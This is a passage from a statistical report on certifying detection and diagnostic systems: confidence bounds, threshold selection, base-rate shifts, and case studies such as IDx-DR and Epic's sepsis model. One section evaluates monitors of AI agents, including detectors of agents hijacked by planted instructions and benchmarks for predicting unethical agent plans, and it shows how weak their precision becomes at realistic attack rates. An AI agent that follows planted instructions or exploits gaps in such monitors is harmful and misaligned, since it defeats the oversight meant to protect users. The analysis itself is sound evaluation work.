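Repeated attempts weaken the protection. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so a vendor who keeps retaking the test on fresh cases has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. A certifier should count the attempts or require more confidence at each one.

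The sample certificate requires many test cases because its limits (12% misses and 1.2% false alarms) are close to the system's real rates (10% and 1%). To have a 90% chance of meeting each limit, the laboratory needs roughly 2,100 targets and 23,500 non-targets, which gives it about an 81% chance of meeting both. Without enrichment, the laboratory would need to collect 21 million cases at site C to get that many targets.

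The 50% PPV floor from the section on legal standards is even harder to demonstrate at site C, where it limits the false positive rate to about 0.009%. A laboratory could demonstrate it with about 34,000 non-targets and no false alarms. If the system's true rate were half the limit, the test would need about 220,000 non-targets to give the system an 82% chance of passing.

### Cases that come in clusters

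All these numbers assume independent cases. Ten photographs of one patient's eye are not ten independent cases, because whatever fools the system in the first will probably fool it in the others. The usual adjustment divides the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for exact repeats.

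The FAA's model scenario for explosives detectors had nine readings of each of 120 bags without explosives, or 1,080 readings in all. If a machine gave no false alarms and the readings were independent, its false alarm rate would be below 0.28% with 95% confidence. If all nine readings of a bag always agreed, the test would count as only 120 independent cases, and the bound would be 2.5%. If ρ, the correlation between readings of the same bag, were 0.5, the test would count as 216 cases, and the bound would be 1.4%. A tester can estimate ρ from the readings if they record which bag each one came from.

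When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the eye-reading system, it set conditions for all software of that kind. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the agency's decision summary, one of them forbids developers to treat several samples from one patient as independent without adequate justification. A consistency study in the same document, in which staff photographed 24 people ten times each, shows why. The software gave a consistent answer in all but one of the 235 usable sets of images (99.6%). If the sets are treated as independent, the upper bound on the rate of contradictory answers is 2%. But the result changed with the photograph for one person in 24, so the upper bound on the share of such people is 18%.

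Biometric testers have the problem on a large scale because they can compare every volunteer with every other. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025), an industry standard for fingerprint and face login, covers the rule of three and bootstrapping, in which a tester repeatedly redraws the sample at random and recalculates the error rate to see how much it varies. If the tester redraws whole people rather than single comparisons, the variation will reflect the number of people. The simplest protection is to use one case per person, if there are enough people.

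### Choosing the threshold on the test set

The binomial bound also assumes that the laboratory chose the threshold before it saw the test cases. At any one threshold, the bound is too low at most 5% of the time. If the laboratory calculates bounds at three thresholds, the chance that at least one is too low may be as high as 15%, and at twenty thresholds this limit reaches 100%. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their errors, so the real chance is smaller, but the laboratory doesn't know by how much. If it picks the threshold with the best result, it is more likely to pick one that produced few errors by chance.

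Choosing a threshold by its observed false positive rate alone is even worse, for the reasons given in the section on error costs. Cross-validation, which averages the observed rate over several parts of the data, does not help. In a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, thresholds chosen by cross-validation had an actual false positive rate above the cap about half the time.

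One remedy is to split the cases, choose a threshold on the first part and certify that single threshold on the second. If the threshold then fails, though, the laboratory has used up its cases and has nothing to offer. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a procedure that tests many thresholds on the same cases and keeps the guarantee. It runs as follows:

1. Train the system and freeze it. Write down the candidate thresholds, the error limit and the accepted chance of certifying a bad threshold, all before looking at the test cases.
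2. For each candidate, start from the assumption that its true error rate is above the limit.
3. Run the test cases. For each candidate, calculate the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly at the limit. This is the p-value, and for simple right-or-wrong outcomes it comes from the binomial formula above.
4. Reject the assumption only where the p-value is small enough, after allowing for the number of candidates.
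5. Choose any threshold that survives, for any reason, even one based on the same cases. If none survives, certify nothing.

Step 4 can be done in more than one way. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted chance by the number of candidates. Fixed-sequence testing goes through the candidates in an order chosen beforehand, starting with the safest, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. Suppose a laboratory tests the example system on 10,000 non-targets, with the certificate's 1.2% limit and five candidate thresholds:

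| Sensitivity | False alarms in 10,000 | p-value | Bonferroni (needs 1%) | Fixed sequence (needs 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 | under 0.1% | pass | pass |
| 85% | 52 | under 0.1% | pass | pass |
| 90% | 99 | 2.7% | fail | pass |
| 92% | 148 | over 99% | fail | fail, stop |
| 94% | 205 | over 99% | fail | not tested |

The laboratory can get 90% sensitivity with the fixed sequence but only 85% with the Bonferroni correction, and the guarantee is the same.

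A laboratory can test five thresholds in sequence at 5% each, without correcting for the number of tests, if it stops at the first failure. To certify a bad threshold, it would first have to pass the earliest bad one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The order has to be fixed in advance. For false alarms, a good order is easy to find. Loosening the threshold can only add false alarms, so the laboratory can start with the strictest threshold and work toward the loosest.

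With limits on both sensitivity and false alarms, there is no obvious order in which to test thresholds, since strict ones fail on sensitivity and loose ones on false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues give each threshold the larger of its two p-values, so it has to pass on both limits, and suggest using separate data to find a promising order. In one experiment they set three limits on an object detector at once. They also tried a single bound that holds at every threshold simultaneously, which is simpler to explain but performed poorly because it guarantees more than the user needs.

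Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested the procedure on fast models that score a message or document for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to block it. They limited the share of targets among the cases that the system lets through. They tried 47 combinations of model and data set at six limits, and accepted a 10% chance of certifying a bad threshold. On fresh test data, thresholds chosen by the observed rate exceeded the limit in 51.7% of the settings where they could measure a rate, compared with 7.8% for Learn then Test. Treating the model's score as a true probability exceeded the limit in 42%, including one case that exceeded a 5% limit by 73 percentage points.

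However, the procedure often certified nothing, finding an acceptable threshold for only 10 of the 47 combinations at the 5% limit and 36 at the 50% limit. Some of the models separated the two groups badly, and the calibration sets, of 250 to 1,051 cases, were too small to prove much. When no threshold passed, Messoudi and Mansar had the system fall back on the cautious action, such as blocking every message.

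A certifier should allow for the possibility that no rule passes, and report that result plainly. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which applies one set of bounds to a fixed family of image-classification rules, returns "not certified" in that case and reports the error rate as undefined, never as zero. Its guarantee, like all the bounds in this section, requires that future cases come from the same population as the test cases.

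### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR was the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. It screens for diabetic eye damage that is "more than mild", the point at which a patient should see a specialist. The trial behind the authorisation is a nearly ideal example of a certification test, but people often misreport what it proved.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with eye damage, at ten American primary care sites in 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the AI after four hours' training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures with another camera, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these by majority vote, without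 seeing the AI's output. IDx, which made the system, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder. To prevent interference, an outside contractor locked the software, with its threshold already set, and kept the company away from it until the data were final.

Of the 900 people, 892 completed the procedures and 819 had both a grade and an AI result. The AI flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%.

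The paper's abstract reports that the system exceeded its "superiority endpoints" of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the FDA's summary calls the same figures "performance thresholds". But according to the Methods section, the trial set out to reject the hypotheses that sensitivity was below 75% and specificity was below 77.5%. The 85% and 82.5% were the alternatives, the rates that the planners assumed when they calculated the sample size. They calculated that 149 patients with the disease and 682 without it would give at least an 85% chance of success if the system achieved those rates.

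The trial rejected both hypotheses, each with the required 97.5% confidence. The lower bounds were 81.1% for sensitivity and 86.5% for specificity. (Exact binomial bounds on the same counts are slightly higher, about 82% and 87%.) The trial therefore showed that specificity was above its 82.5% endpoint and that sensitivity was above 75%, and even above 81%, but not that sensitivity was above 85%. The sensitivity estimate was above 85%, but a system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would have done as well or better about one time in five. Worded like the sample certificate, the result is that IDx-DR misses at most 19% of patients with the disease and wrongly refers at most 13.5% of those without it, with 97.5% confidence in each limit.

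A stricter rule was available. *A strategy for validation of variables*, which concerns diagnoses that software extracts from health records, counts a validation as successful only if the lower confidence bound itself clears the limit. It sets the sample size at

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ (p − limit)²

where p is the rate the testers expect. For an expected 87.2% and a limit of 85%, that is about 890 patients with the disease, four and a half times as many as the trial had. Even then the bound would clear 85% only about half the time, and an 80% chance would take roughly 2,000. A company might fairly say that this is too much to ask. The regulator could then certify "above 80%", which the trial did support, instead of using 85% as if the trial had proved it.

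Abràmoff and colleagues don't explain why they chose 75%, but they cite earlier studies in which eye specialists examining patients directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. A system that clears 75% would catch a larger share of cases than the specialists did in those studies. That is a reasonable argument for authorising it, though catching more than 75% of cases is a different claim from catching 85%.

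### Enrichment and missing patients

Partway through the study, the organisers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar, who were more likely to have the disease. A statistician who couldn't see any results made that decision. The change brought in 319 people, including 101 of the 198 with the disease. Of the 500 analysed patients recruited normally, 97 (about 19%) had it.

Extra recruits with poor control might also have eyes that are harder to identify as disease-free, so the analysts had planned to adjust the specificity to what it would have been without them, which raised it from 89.5% to 90.7%. They planned no such correction for sensitivity, although the FDA's summary describes the 87.2% as corrected for enrichment. The spectrum effect could therefore inflate the sensitivity if the added patients had more severe disease, but the published counts suggest the inflation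 would be small. The AI caught 37 of the 38 patients with sight-threatening damage and 136 of the other 160, or 85%. A clinic with no severe cases would see a sensitivity of about 85%, provided its milder cases were like the trial's.

Of the 73 patients left out of the analysis, 33 had photographs that the AI could not read. If a clinic refers all such patients, as the label allows, the sensitivity is 88% and the specificity 86%. The other 40 (35 in some places in the FDA's summary) had no grade from the reading centre. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case by assuming the AI was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% (interval 76.7% to 84.2%), and specificity was 89.8%.

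They conclude that the worst case would still rule out the original hypotheses. That is safe for specificity, but the margin for sensitivity is smaller than the interval suggests. A fall to 80.7% implies about 16 extra misses, or 173 of 214 patients detected, and the exact lower bound for that count is 74.9%, just below the 75% the trial had to beat. The published interval is about as narrow as one would expect from 400 patients with the disease. Still, the worst case is very pessimistic, since it assumes the AI was wrong about all 40, and most trials do not report one.

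A confidence bound accounts only for sampling error, and other differences between tests can also change the result. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87% in its clinical trial, while a nearly identical version had 97% on a laboratory data set. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to less skilled photographers and partly to a stricter reference standard, since graders in the laboratory study had judged the same flat photographs that the AI saw. Testing more laboratory cases would not have revealed the difference.

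The FDA requires developers of such software to report PPV. IDx-DR's was 72.7% in the trial, where about 24% of the analysed patients had the disease. If a clinic used it on 1,000 patients of whom 5% had the disease, it would flag about 44 of the 50 who did and about 99 of the 950 who didn't, so roughly 30% of the patients it flagged would have the disease. If its sensitivity and specificity were at the trial's lower confidence bounds, the figure would be 24%.

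## Applying the result where base rates differ

IDx-DR's PPV was 73% in its trial and was forecast to fall to about 30% in a clinic with fewer cases. The forecast changes only the base rate, so it assumes label shift, meaning that diseased and healthy eyes in the clinic look like their counterparts in the trial.

### One test, many sites

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) formally states the label shift assumption. Let x be everything the system receives about a case, and y what the case really is. The probability of x given y is assumed to be the same at the old site and the new one, while the probability of y may change. The paper calls this assumption strong, but reasonable where y causes x. In its example, a hospital trains a pneumonia detector in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and is still using it during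 a January outbreak. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, but more patients have it in January.

The rival assumption, covariate shift, is that the probability of y given x stays the same. A patient with a particular cough would then be no more likely to have pneumonia during an outbreak than before it, which is hard to believe. Covariate shift is more plausible when x comes first and helps to cause y. Tools that predict violence may fit this description, since a defendant's history precedes any offence they predict. If so, a 30% risk score would still mean a 30% chance of violence in a county with less violence, and adjusting it for the lower base rate would be a mistake.

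If label shift holds, the error rates carry over because the system's output depends only on x. One laboratory test is then enough for every site to forecast its own PPV.

It is hard to check such a forecast, because people who have only a detector's flags seldom learn which ones are wrong. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, had a case where they could find out. Their detector searched the price record of a stock-index future for the jumps that follow official economic news, and they had the official release dates to compare with its flags. They ran it on three lists of candidate times:

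| Candidate times | Number | Base rate | Flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting calendar | 140 | 100% | 126 | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month | 200 | 82% | 122 | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 18% |

Bayes' rule predicts a PPV of 17.7% on the third list, close to the measured 18.3%, whereas averaging the first two PPVs would predict 95.5%. A certifier's forecast would be slightly less accurate, because Huang and colleagues used the sensitivity measured on each list (90% for the meeting calendar and about two-thirds for the others), and a certifier wouldn't have the third list's sensitivity. With the combined sensitivity from the first two lists, the forecast is about 20%, which is still close.

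The meeting calendar could not be used to measure false alarms, because every time on it was a real release. The detector's false positive rate was 36%, because it required a two-minute price move only ten times as large as the normal one-second variation, and ordinary drift over two minutes is about eleven times that variation.

### A certificate with a range of base rates

The section on legal standards worked out the likelihood ratio that a site needs. For a system whose ratio is already known, solving the same formula for the base rate gives the lowest one at which a PPV floor α holds:

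lowest base rate = α ÷ [α + (1 − α) × likelihood ratio]

The example system has a ratio of 90 at the rates it achieves, but the sample certificate guarantees only 73:

| PPV floor | Lowest base rate, ratio 90 | Lowest base rate, ratio 73 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.37% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 1.35% |
| 75% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 10.9% |

For a 50% floor, a site where 1.2% of cases are targets falls between the values in the two columns. About 52% of its flags will be correct if the system performs as it did in the test, but the certificate guarantees only 47%. The certifier should use the right-hand column because the true ratio may be lower than the observed one.

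The ratio of 73 comes from dividing one 95% confidence limit by another, so the chance that both limits hold may be as low as 90%. For 95% confidence in the ratio, the laboratory should calculate each limit at 97.5% confidence.

A smaller test narrows the range of base rates much more. If the laboratory had seen ten false alarms in 1,000 non-targets, the upper bound on the false positive rate would be 1.7%. With the same 88% sensitivity, the ratio of sensitivity to that bound would be 52, and the lowest base rate for a 50% floor would be 1.9%. With one false alarm in 100 non-targets, the lowest base rate would be about 5%.

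The range also needs an upper end, because the more common targets are, the more of them are among the cases the system lets through. The odds that an unflagged case is a target are the base-rate odds multiplied by the miss rate and divided by the specificity. At the certified limits the multiplier is 0.12 ÷ 0.988, or 0.121. If a site can accept at most 5% targets among its unflagged cases, its base rate can be no higher than 30%. The certificate could then add a sentence:

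When between 1.4% and 30% of cases are targets, at least half of the flagged cases and at most 5% of the unflagged cases are targets.

Site A is inside this range, site B is just below it, and site C is far below it. A manager at site B would know this before buying the system and could ask for a stricter threshold, or use other information to scan only the cases more likely to be targets. But any target she doesn't scan is a miss that the certificate doesn't cover.

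A site that sets a cost ratio instead of a PPV floor gets a different range of base rates. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the system at its certified limits is better than both flagging everyone and flagging no one when the base rate is between about 1 in 3,700 and 14%. Site B is inside that range and site A is above it, so none of the three sites is inside both ranges. A certificate should therefore state which requirement its range satisfies.

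### Estimating a base rate without labels

The range is no use to a site that doesn't know its own base rate. A clinic may have records or disease surveys to go by. Otherwise, if label shift holds, it can try to estimate the rate from the system's flags with Rogan and Gladen's correction, using the system's error rates instead of a human grader's:

π = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

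At site A the system flags 18,800 of 100,000 cases, so the estimated base rate is (0.188 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89, or 20%. At site B it flags 1,890, and the estimate is 1.0%. Lipton and colleagues extend the method to any number of categories by inverting the whole table of errors. The method works even if the system's scores are poorly calibrated, provided its outputs differ enough between categories.

Another method uses the probabilities themselves. Saerens and colleagues proposed it in 2002, and *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) sets out the steps. It is an example of expectation-maximisation, a general technique that alternates between guessing the unknown labels and updating the quantity of interest:

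1. Begin with the base rate in the training data as the first guess, and with the system's probability for each new case.
2. Turn each probability into odds, multiply by the odds of the current guess divided by the odds of the training base rate, and turn the result back into a probability.
3. Average these probabilities over all the new cases. The average is the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

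Suppose the example system learned its probabilities from data in which half the cases were targets, and reports only whether it flags a case. With that base rate, a flagged case has a 98.9% chance of being a target, and an unflagged case has a 9.2% chance. At site A, where the system flags 18.8% of cases, the estimated base rate goes from 50% to 26.0%, 21.0%, 20.2% and then settles at 20.0%.

With only two possible outputs, this gives the same answer as inverting the error table. With full scores it can do better, because a very high score is stronger evidence than one just above the threshold, but the probabilities have to be well calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) reports that expectation-maximisation did best in earlier comparisons but needs accurate probabilities for every category. The paper's alternative method starts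 with the cases the system is most confident about, then goes through the rest one at a time, updating its estimate of the base rate after each. It uses only the likeliest label for each case, so it can tolerate worse calibration, and it beat expectation-maximisation on two standard small-image datasets.

Those sets have ten categories each, and none is as rare as a target at site C. Counting each case's most likely label is risky at site C because, under the bell-curve model, only about three of its 100,000 cases would have at least a 50% chance of being targets, although ten are targets.

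Both methods also treat any change in the number of flags as a change in the base rate. Suppose a new camera at site B doubles the false positive rate to 2%. The system then flags 2,880 cases, and the formula gives a base rate of 2.1%. The managers would conclude that their site had moved into the certified range, when the PPV had dropped from 48% to 31%.

### Why the estimate fails for rare targets

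At site C the system flags about 1,009 of every 100,000 cases, and nine of those flagged are targets. The formula gives the correct base rate, 0.01%, if the number flagged is exactly 1,009. But chance typically moves that number by about 32 in either direction, so the estimate will be zero or negative about four times in ten.

More cases from site C would reduce that error, but not the error in the laboratory's estimate of the false positive rate. If the laboratory tested 10,000 non-targets, its estimate of 1% has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, ten times site C's base rate. If the true false positive rate were 1.1%, the formula would give a base rate of 0.12%, twelve times the true one. The laboratory would need to test about 16 million non-targets to reduce the standard error to a quarter of the base rate.

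The better option is to label some cases. Staff at site C have to check the 1,009 flagged cases anyway. If they confirm nine targets and the system catches 90% of all targets, there were about ten among the 100,000 cases. Nine confirmed targets are consistent with a base rate anywhere from 0.005% to 0.019%, but even the upper figure is far below the certified range. This estimate assumes that the system's sensitivity carries over to site C, but it doesn't depend on the false positive rate.

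### Adjusting the scores for a new site

Once a site knows its base rate, it can also correct the system's scores. If a score is a calibrated probability, the site multiplies the score's odds by the odds of its own base rate, then divides by the odds of the test set's base rate. Suppose the sample certificate's threshold of 0.87 is a calibrated probability from a test set in which half the cases were targets. A case scoring exactly 0.87 would then have a 62% chance of being a target at site A, 6% at site B and 0.07% at site C.

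Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect of omitting this correction. They trained neural networks on 30 public medical image tasks, including X-rays, brain scans, and photographs of the retina and the gut. They tested each network on a set with equal numbers of every category, then on sets where the most common category was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest.

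The probabilities became less accurate as the mix moved away from the balanced set, and thresholds tuned on that set were no longer the best. Reported accuracy changed by as much as 0.18 and F1 by as much as 0.46, both on scales from 0 to 1. Godau and colleagues found 53 papers from 2020 to early 2023 that used these image sets, and only one mentioned recalibration.

Their workflow has five steps:

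1. Estimate the base rates at the new site, and confirm that the disease causes the appearance of the image and not the other way round.
2. Recalibrate the scores on the old labelled cases, weighted to match the new mix.
3. Measure performance by expected cost at the new base rates.
4. Choose the decision with the lowest expected cost for each case.
5. Check the result on real cases from the new site.

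With standard costs, the recalibrated networks' expected cost was on average 25% lower than that of the uncorrected ones. Expected cost estimated from the old data also remained reliable at the new mix, and small errors in the estimated base rates did little harm. The usual recalibration method wasn't enough because it only stretches or shrinks the scores. A change in base rate adds a constant to the logarithm of the odds, so the method that worked also shifts the scores up or down.

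These are good results for a workflow that needs no labels from the new site until the last step, but the test conditions were favourable. Godau and colleagues created the new mixes by resampling images from the same collections, so label shift held by design. In a two-category task, their most extreme mix has one target in eleven cases, nine times the base rate at site B.

The workflow also conflicts with a certificate for a single threshold. If a site recalibrates and applies the same cut-off to the new probabilities, the operating point changes and the certified error rates no longer apply. The solution is to certify several thresholds in advance, with a procedure such as Learn then Test, and to state a range of base rates for each. To reach a PPV of at least 50%, the example system would need a base rate of at least about 5% at its lenient setting, 1.1% at its installed setting, and 0.14%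 at its strict setting. Site B could then use the strict setting, though it would miss 30% of its targets. Site C still couldn't use any of the three settings.

### Too few deaths to set a threshold

A new site may have some labelled cases of its own but too few to support a safe threshold. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with lung cancer patients in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*. They took models trained on one group to predict death within two years and applied them to another group of 123, of whom 28 (23%) had died.

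Conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible labels, and uses labelled cases to choose a threshold so that the set contains the true label at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. In triage, the system releases a patient without review if the set contains only "survives", flags the patient if it contains only "dies", and otherwise sends the case to a doctor. Li and colleagues repeatedly split the 123 patients into 31 for correcting the scores to the new base rate, 31 for setting the threshold and 61 for checking the results.

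With uncorrected scores, the model based on clinical data sent every patient to human review. After the correction it sent only 42.5%, and the prediction sets contained the true label 91% of the time, as guaranteed. But it released 39% of the patients who died. Survivors outnumbered deaths by more than three to one, so they largely determined the threshold, and the guarantee covered only the average over all patients.

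If the sets include the true outcome at least 90% of the time and a share π of patients die, the sets must include "dies" for at least 1 − 0.1/π of the patients who die. That minimum is 56% in this group. At site B's base rate it is zero, so a system could meet a 90% guarantee while releasing every target.

One fix is to set a separate threshold for the patients who died. With a 10% error rate, this requires at least nine deaths among the cases used to set it, because with fewer, even the most extreme score observed can't support 90% confidence. A sample of 31 patients included about seven deaths on average, and 77% of the splits had eight or fewer. In those splits, the method had to include "dies" in every prediction set, so it could release nobody. Over all the splits, it released only 1.7% of the patients who died, but it sent 96% of all patients to review.

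Using 61 patients to set the threshold nearly always gave enough deaths, but it left only 31 patients for checking the result, and the method still sent 85% of patients to review. Li and colleagues conclude that these data can't support a rule that safely releases many patients. Collecting nine labelled targets would take about 900 cases at site B and about 90,000 at site C.

The audit also tested a method designed for label shift. With the clinical model, it sent every patient to review. With a model based on scans, it released 85% of the patients who died. The audit covers one small group of patients whose records happened to be complete, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the minimum of nine deaths follows from the method and would apply to any disease.

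### Monitors for AI agents

Developers increasingly use one AI system to monitor another and flag harmful actions for a human to examine. Harmful actions are rare, but most tests of these monitors include many of them. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven published evaluations of detectors for misbehaving agents, such as those following instructions an attacker planted in something they read. Attacks or other abnormal behaviour made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied the share.

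They then trained their own detectors and calculated the results for a 2% attack rate. One with an AUC of 0.879 had a PPV of 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for each real attack. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 4, close to the COMPAS figure. The PPV ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when they changed only the share of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. A publicly released monitor that uses a language model to judge each step had an AUC of 0.930 on recorded agent sessions, but a PPV of 9.6% at the same attack rate.

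If a monitor flags a session whenever it flags any step, longer harmless sessions are more likely to be flagged. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless 20-step sessions. A certificate therefore has to specify whether a case is a step or a session, because both the base rate and the false positive rate depend on that choice.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a harder task. The monitor reads the early steps of a plan, each of which looks acceptable, and has to predict whether the plan will end in something unethical. In the benchmark's example, a professor standardises grading across a large course and then uses the final review to raise the marks of chosen students. The benchmark pairs ethical and unethical plans for the same task, so half the plans are targets. Its developers recalculated the PPV for a base rate of 8%, which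 is roughly the share of malicious requests among real queries to chatbots. They acknowledge that this isn't the rate at which AI agents misbehave, which is probably much lower. In the table below, the last two columns apply Bayes' rule to the same error rates:

| Monitor | Targets missed | PPV at 8% | PPV at 1% | PPV at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 14% | 35% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 27% | 89% | 49% | 9% |
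| GPT-OSS-120B | 62% | 90% | 50% | 9% |

The developers consider a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of targets and at least 70% of its flags are right. None of the seven models in their main comparison met both conditions, even at a base rate of 8%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct came closest, missing 27% of targets. GPT-5.4 missed 31% but raised no false alarms.

That 100% is uncertain because, by the rule of three, finding no false positives in 1,000 ethical plans rules out only false positive rates above 0.3%. At that rate, GPT-5.4's PPV would be about 95% at a base rate of 8%, 70% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. To show that at least half its flags would be right at a base rate of 0.1%, the developers would need to test it on about 4,300 ethical plans and find no false positives.

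The base rate also determines how much harm gets past a safeguard. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and recommended multiplying each failure rate by how often that kind of request occurs in real use. On one benchmark, the chatbot model Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones. In a log of real conversations, 0.05% of queries were about self-harm and 0.14% were hateful. The model would therefore let through about six times as many hateful requests as self-harm requests, although its failure rate on hateful requests is only about twice as high.

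### Detectors of AI-generated images

The share of images that are AI-generated varies widely from one collection to another. *REALIS* (2026), a test set for detectors of AI-generated images, reports false positive rates on real photographs at the default threshold from under 0.05% to 59%, depending on the detector. Where 1% of images are AI-generated, fewer than 2% of the images that a detector at the top of that range flagged would be AI-generated, even if it missed none.

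Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, compared one detector with a system that combines its scores with those of several others. The test set had 1,000 photographs of real faces and 1,000 faces made by StyleGAN, an image generator from 2019. Both systems were 94.7% accurate:

| | Single detector | Combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.1% | 96.0% |
| False positive rate | 0.7% | 6.6% |
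| PPV at a base rate of 50% | 99% | 94% |
| PPV at 10% | 93% | 62% |
| PPV at 1% | 57% | 13% |
| PPV at 0.1% | 11% | 1.4% |

The single detector and the combined system perform about equally well on the balanced test set, and someone worried about missed fakes might prefer the combined system. But on a website where 1% of images are AI-generated, nearly nine in ten of the combined system's flags would be wrong. The single detector's PPV there would be 57%, but that estimate depends on just seven false alarms among the 1,000 real faces. If its false positive rate were 1.3%, the 95% upper bound, its PPV would be 41%.

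All of these forecasts assume that the error rates carry over, and Singh and colleagues found good reason to doubt it. On a second set of 80 screenshots, neither system did measurably better than chance. They then found that in the part of the face collection they checked, every real face had one set of JPEG compression settings and every generated face had another. A program could have separated the two groups by these settings alone, and the detectors may have partly relied on them. Singh and colleagues suggest resaving both groups with identical settings and repeating the measurement, but have not yet done so. Until someone does, the 57% applies only to images saved the same way as those faces.

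## When the cases change as well as their frequency

A detector that relies on compression settings will fail on images from another source. More ordinary changes can also alter a system's error rates. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises doctors to treat sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable" and leaves the exceptions for more advanced reading. A certifier needs to know the exceptions because the forecasts in the last section changed the base rate but held both error rates fixed.

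### Where targets are common, they look different

Suppose site B is a screening clinic, site A is a hospital eye department, and the system responds to each grade of eye in the same way at both. The two sites differ only in their mix of patients:

| Eye | Flagged | Site B | Site A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.5% | 93% of non-targets | 60% of non-targets |
| Early damage, no treatment needed | 8% | 7% of non-targets | 40% of non-targets |
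| Moderate damage | 85% | 65% of targets | 30% of targets |
| Severe damage | 99% | 35% of targets | 70% of targets |

The system's sensitivity is 90% and its false positive rate 1% at site B, as in the earlier examples, but 95% and 3.5% at site A, the hospital. A laboratory that tested the system at site B and assumed label shift would forecast 800 false alarms per 100,000 cases and a PPV of 96% at site A. The hospital would get 2,800 false alarms and a PPV of 87%. People usually go to a hospital because someone suspects a problem, so even the eyes that need no treatment are in worse condition there.

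Leeflang and colleagues looked for this pattern in 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, about one in three showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra point of prevalence. Going from site B to site A, that would raise the false positive rate from 1% to between 2.9% and 10.5%, giving site A a PPV between 68% and 89%. A certifier can't use the slope as a correction, because this calculation extrapolates a linear trend a long way and most of the meta-analyses showed no clear link. But the results are a reason to distrust a forecast for a site with a very different base rate.

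A laboratory that has measured error rates for each grade can reweight them for a new site's mix of grades, but it can adjust only for differences it recorded. The same article describes an exercise test for heart disease whose likelihood ratio was 17.0 in people with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 and 3.8 in people with higher pressure. If 20% of each group had the disease, a positive result would be right 81% of the time in the first group and 49% in the second.

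### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals installed the model.

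*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021 by University of Michigan researchers, covers 38,455 stays at the university's own hospital. The AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. At the threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of these (67%) and raised alerts on 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Its likelihood ratio was about 1.9, less than half of Pollanen's figure for COMPAS. About 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already acted in most of the sepsis cases the model flagged. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, one for every 38 patients with an alert.

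Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from labelling. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each case from when a clinician intervened. A model trained on those labels learns to recognise patients whom doctors have already recognised. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition of sepsis was of little use to hospitals.

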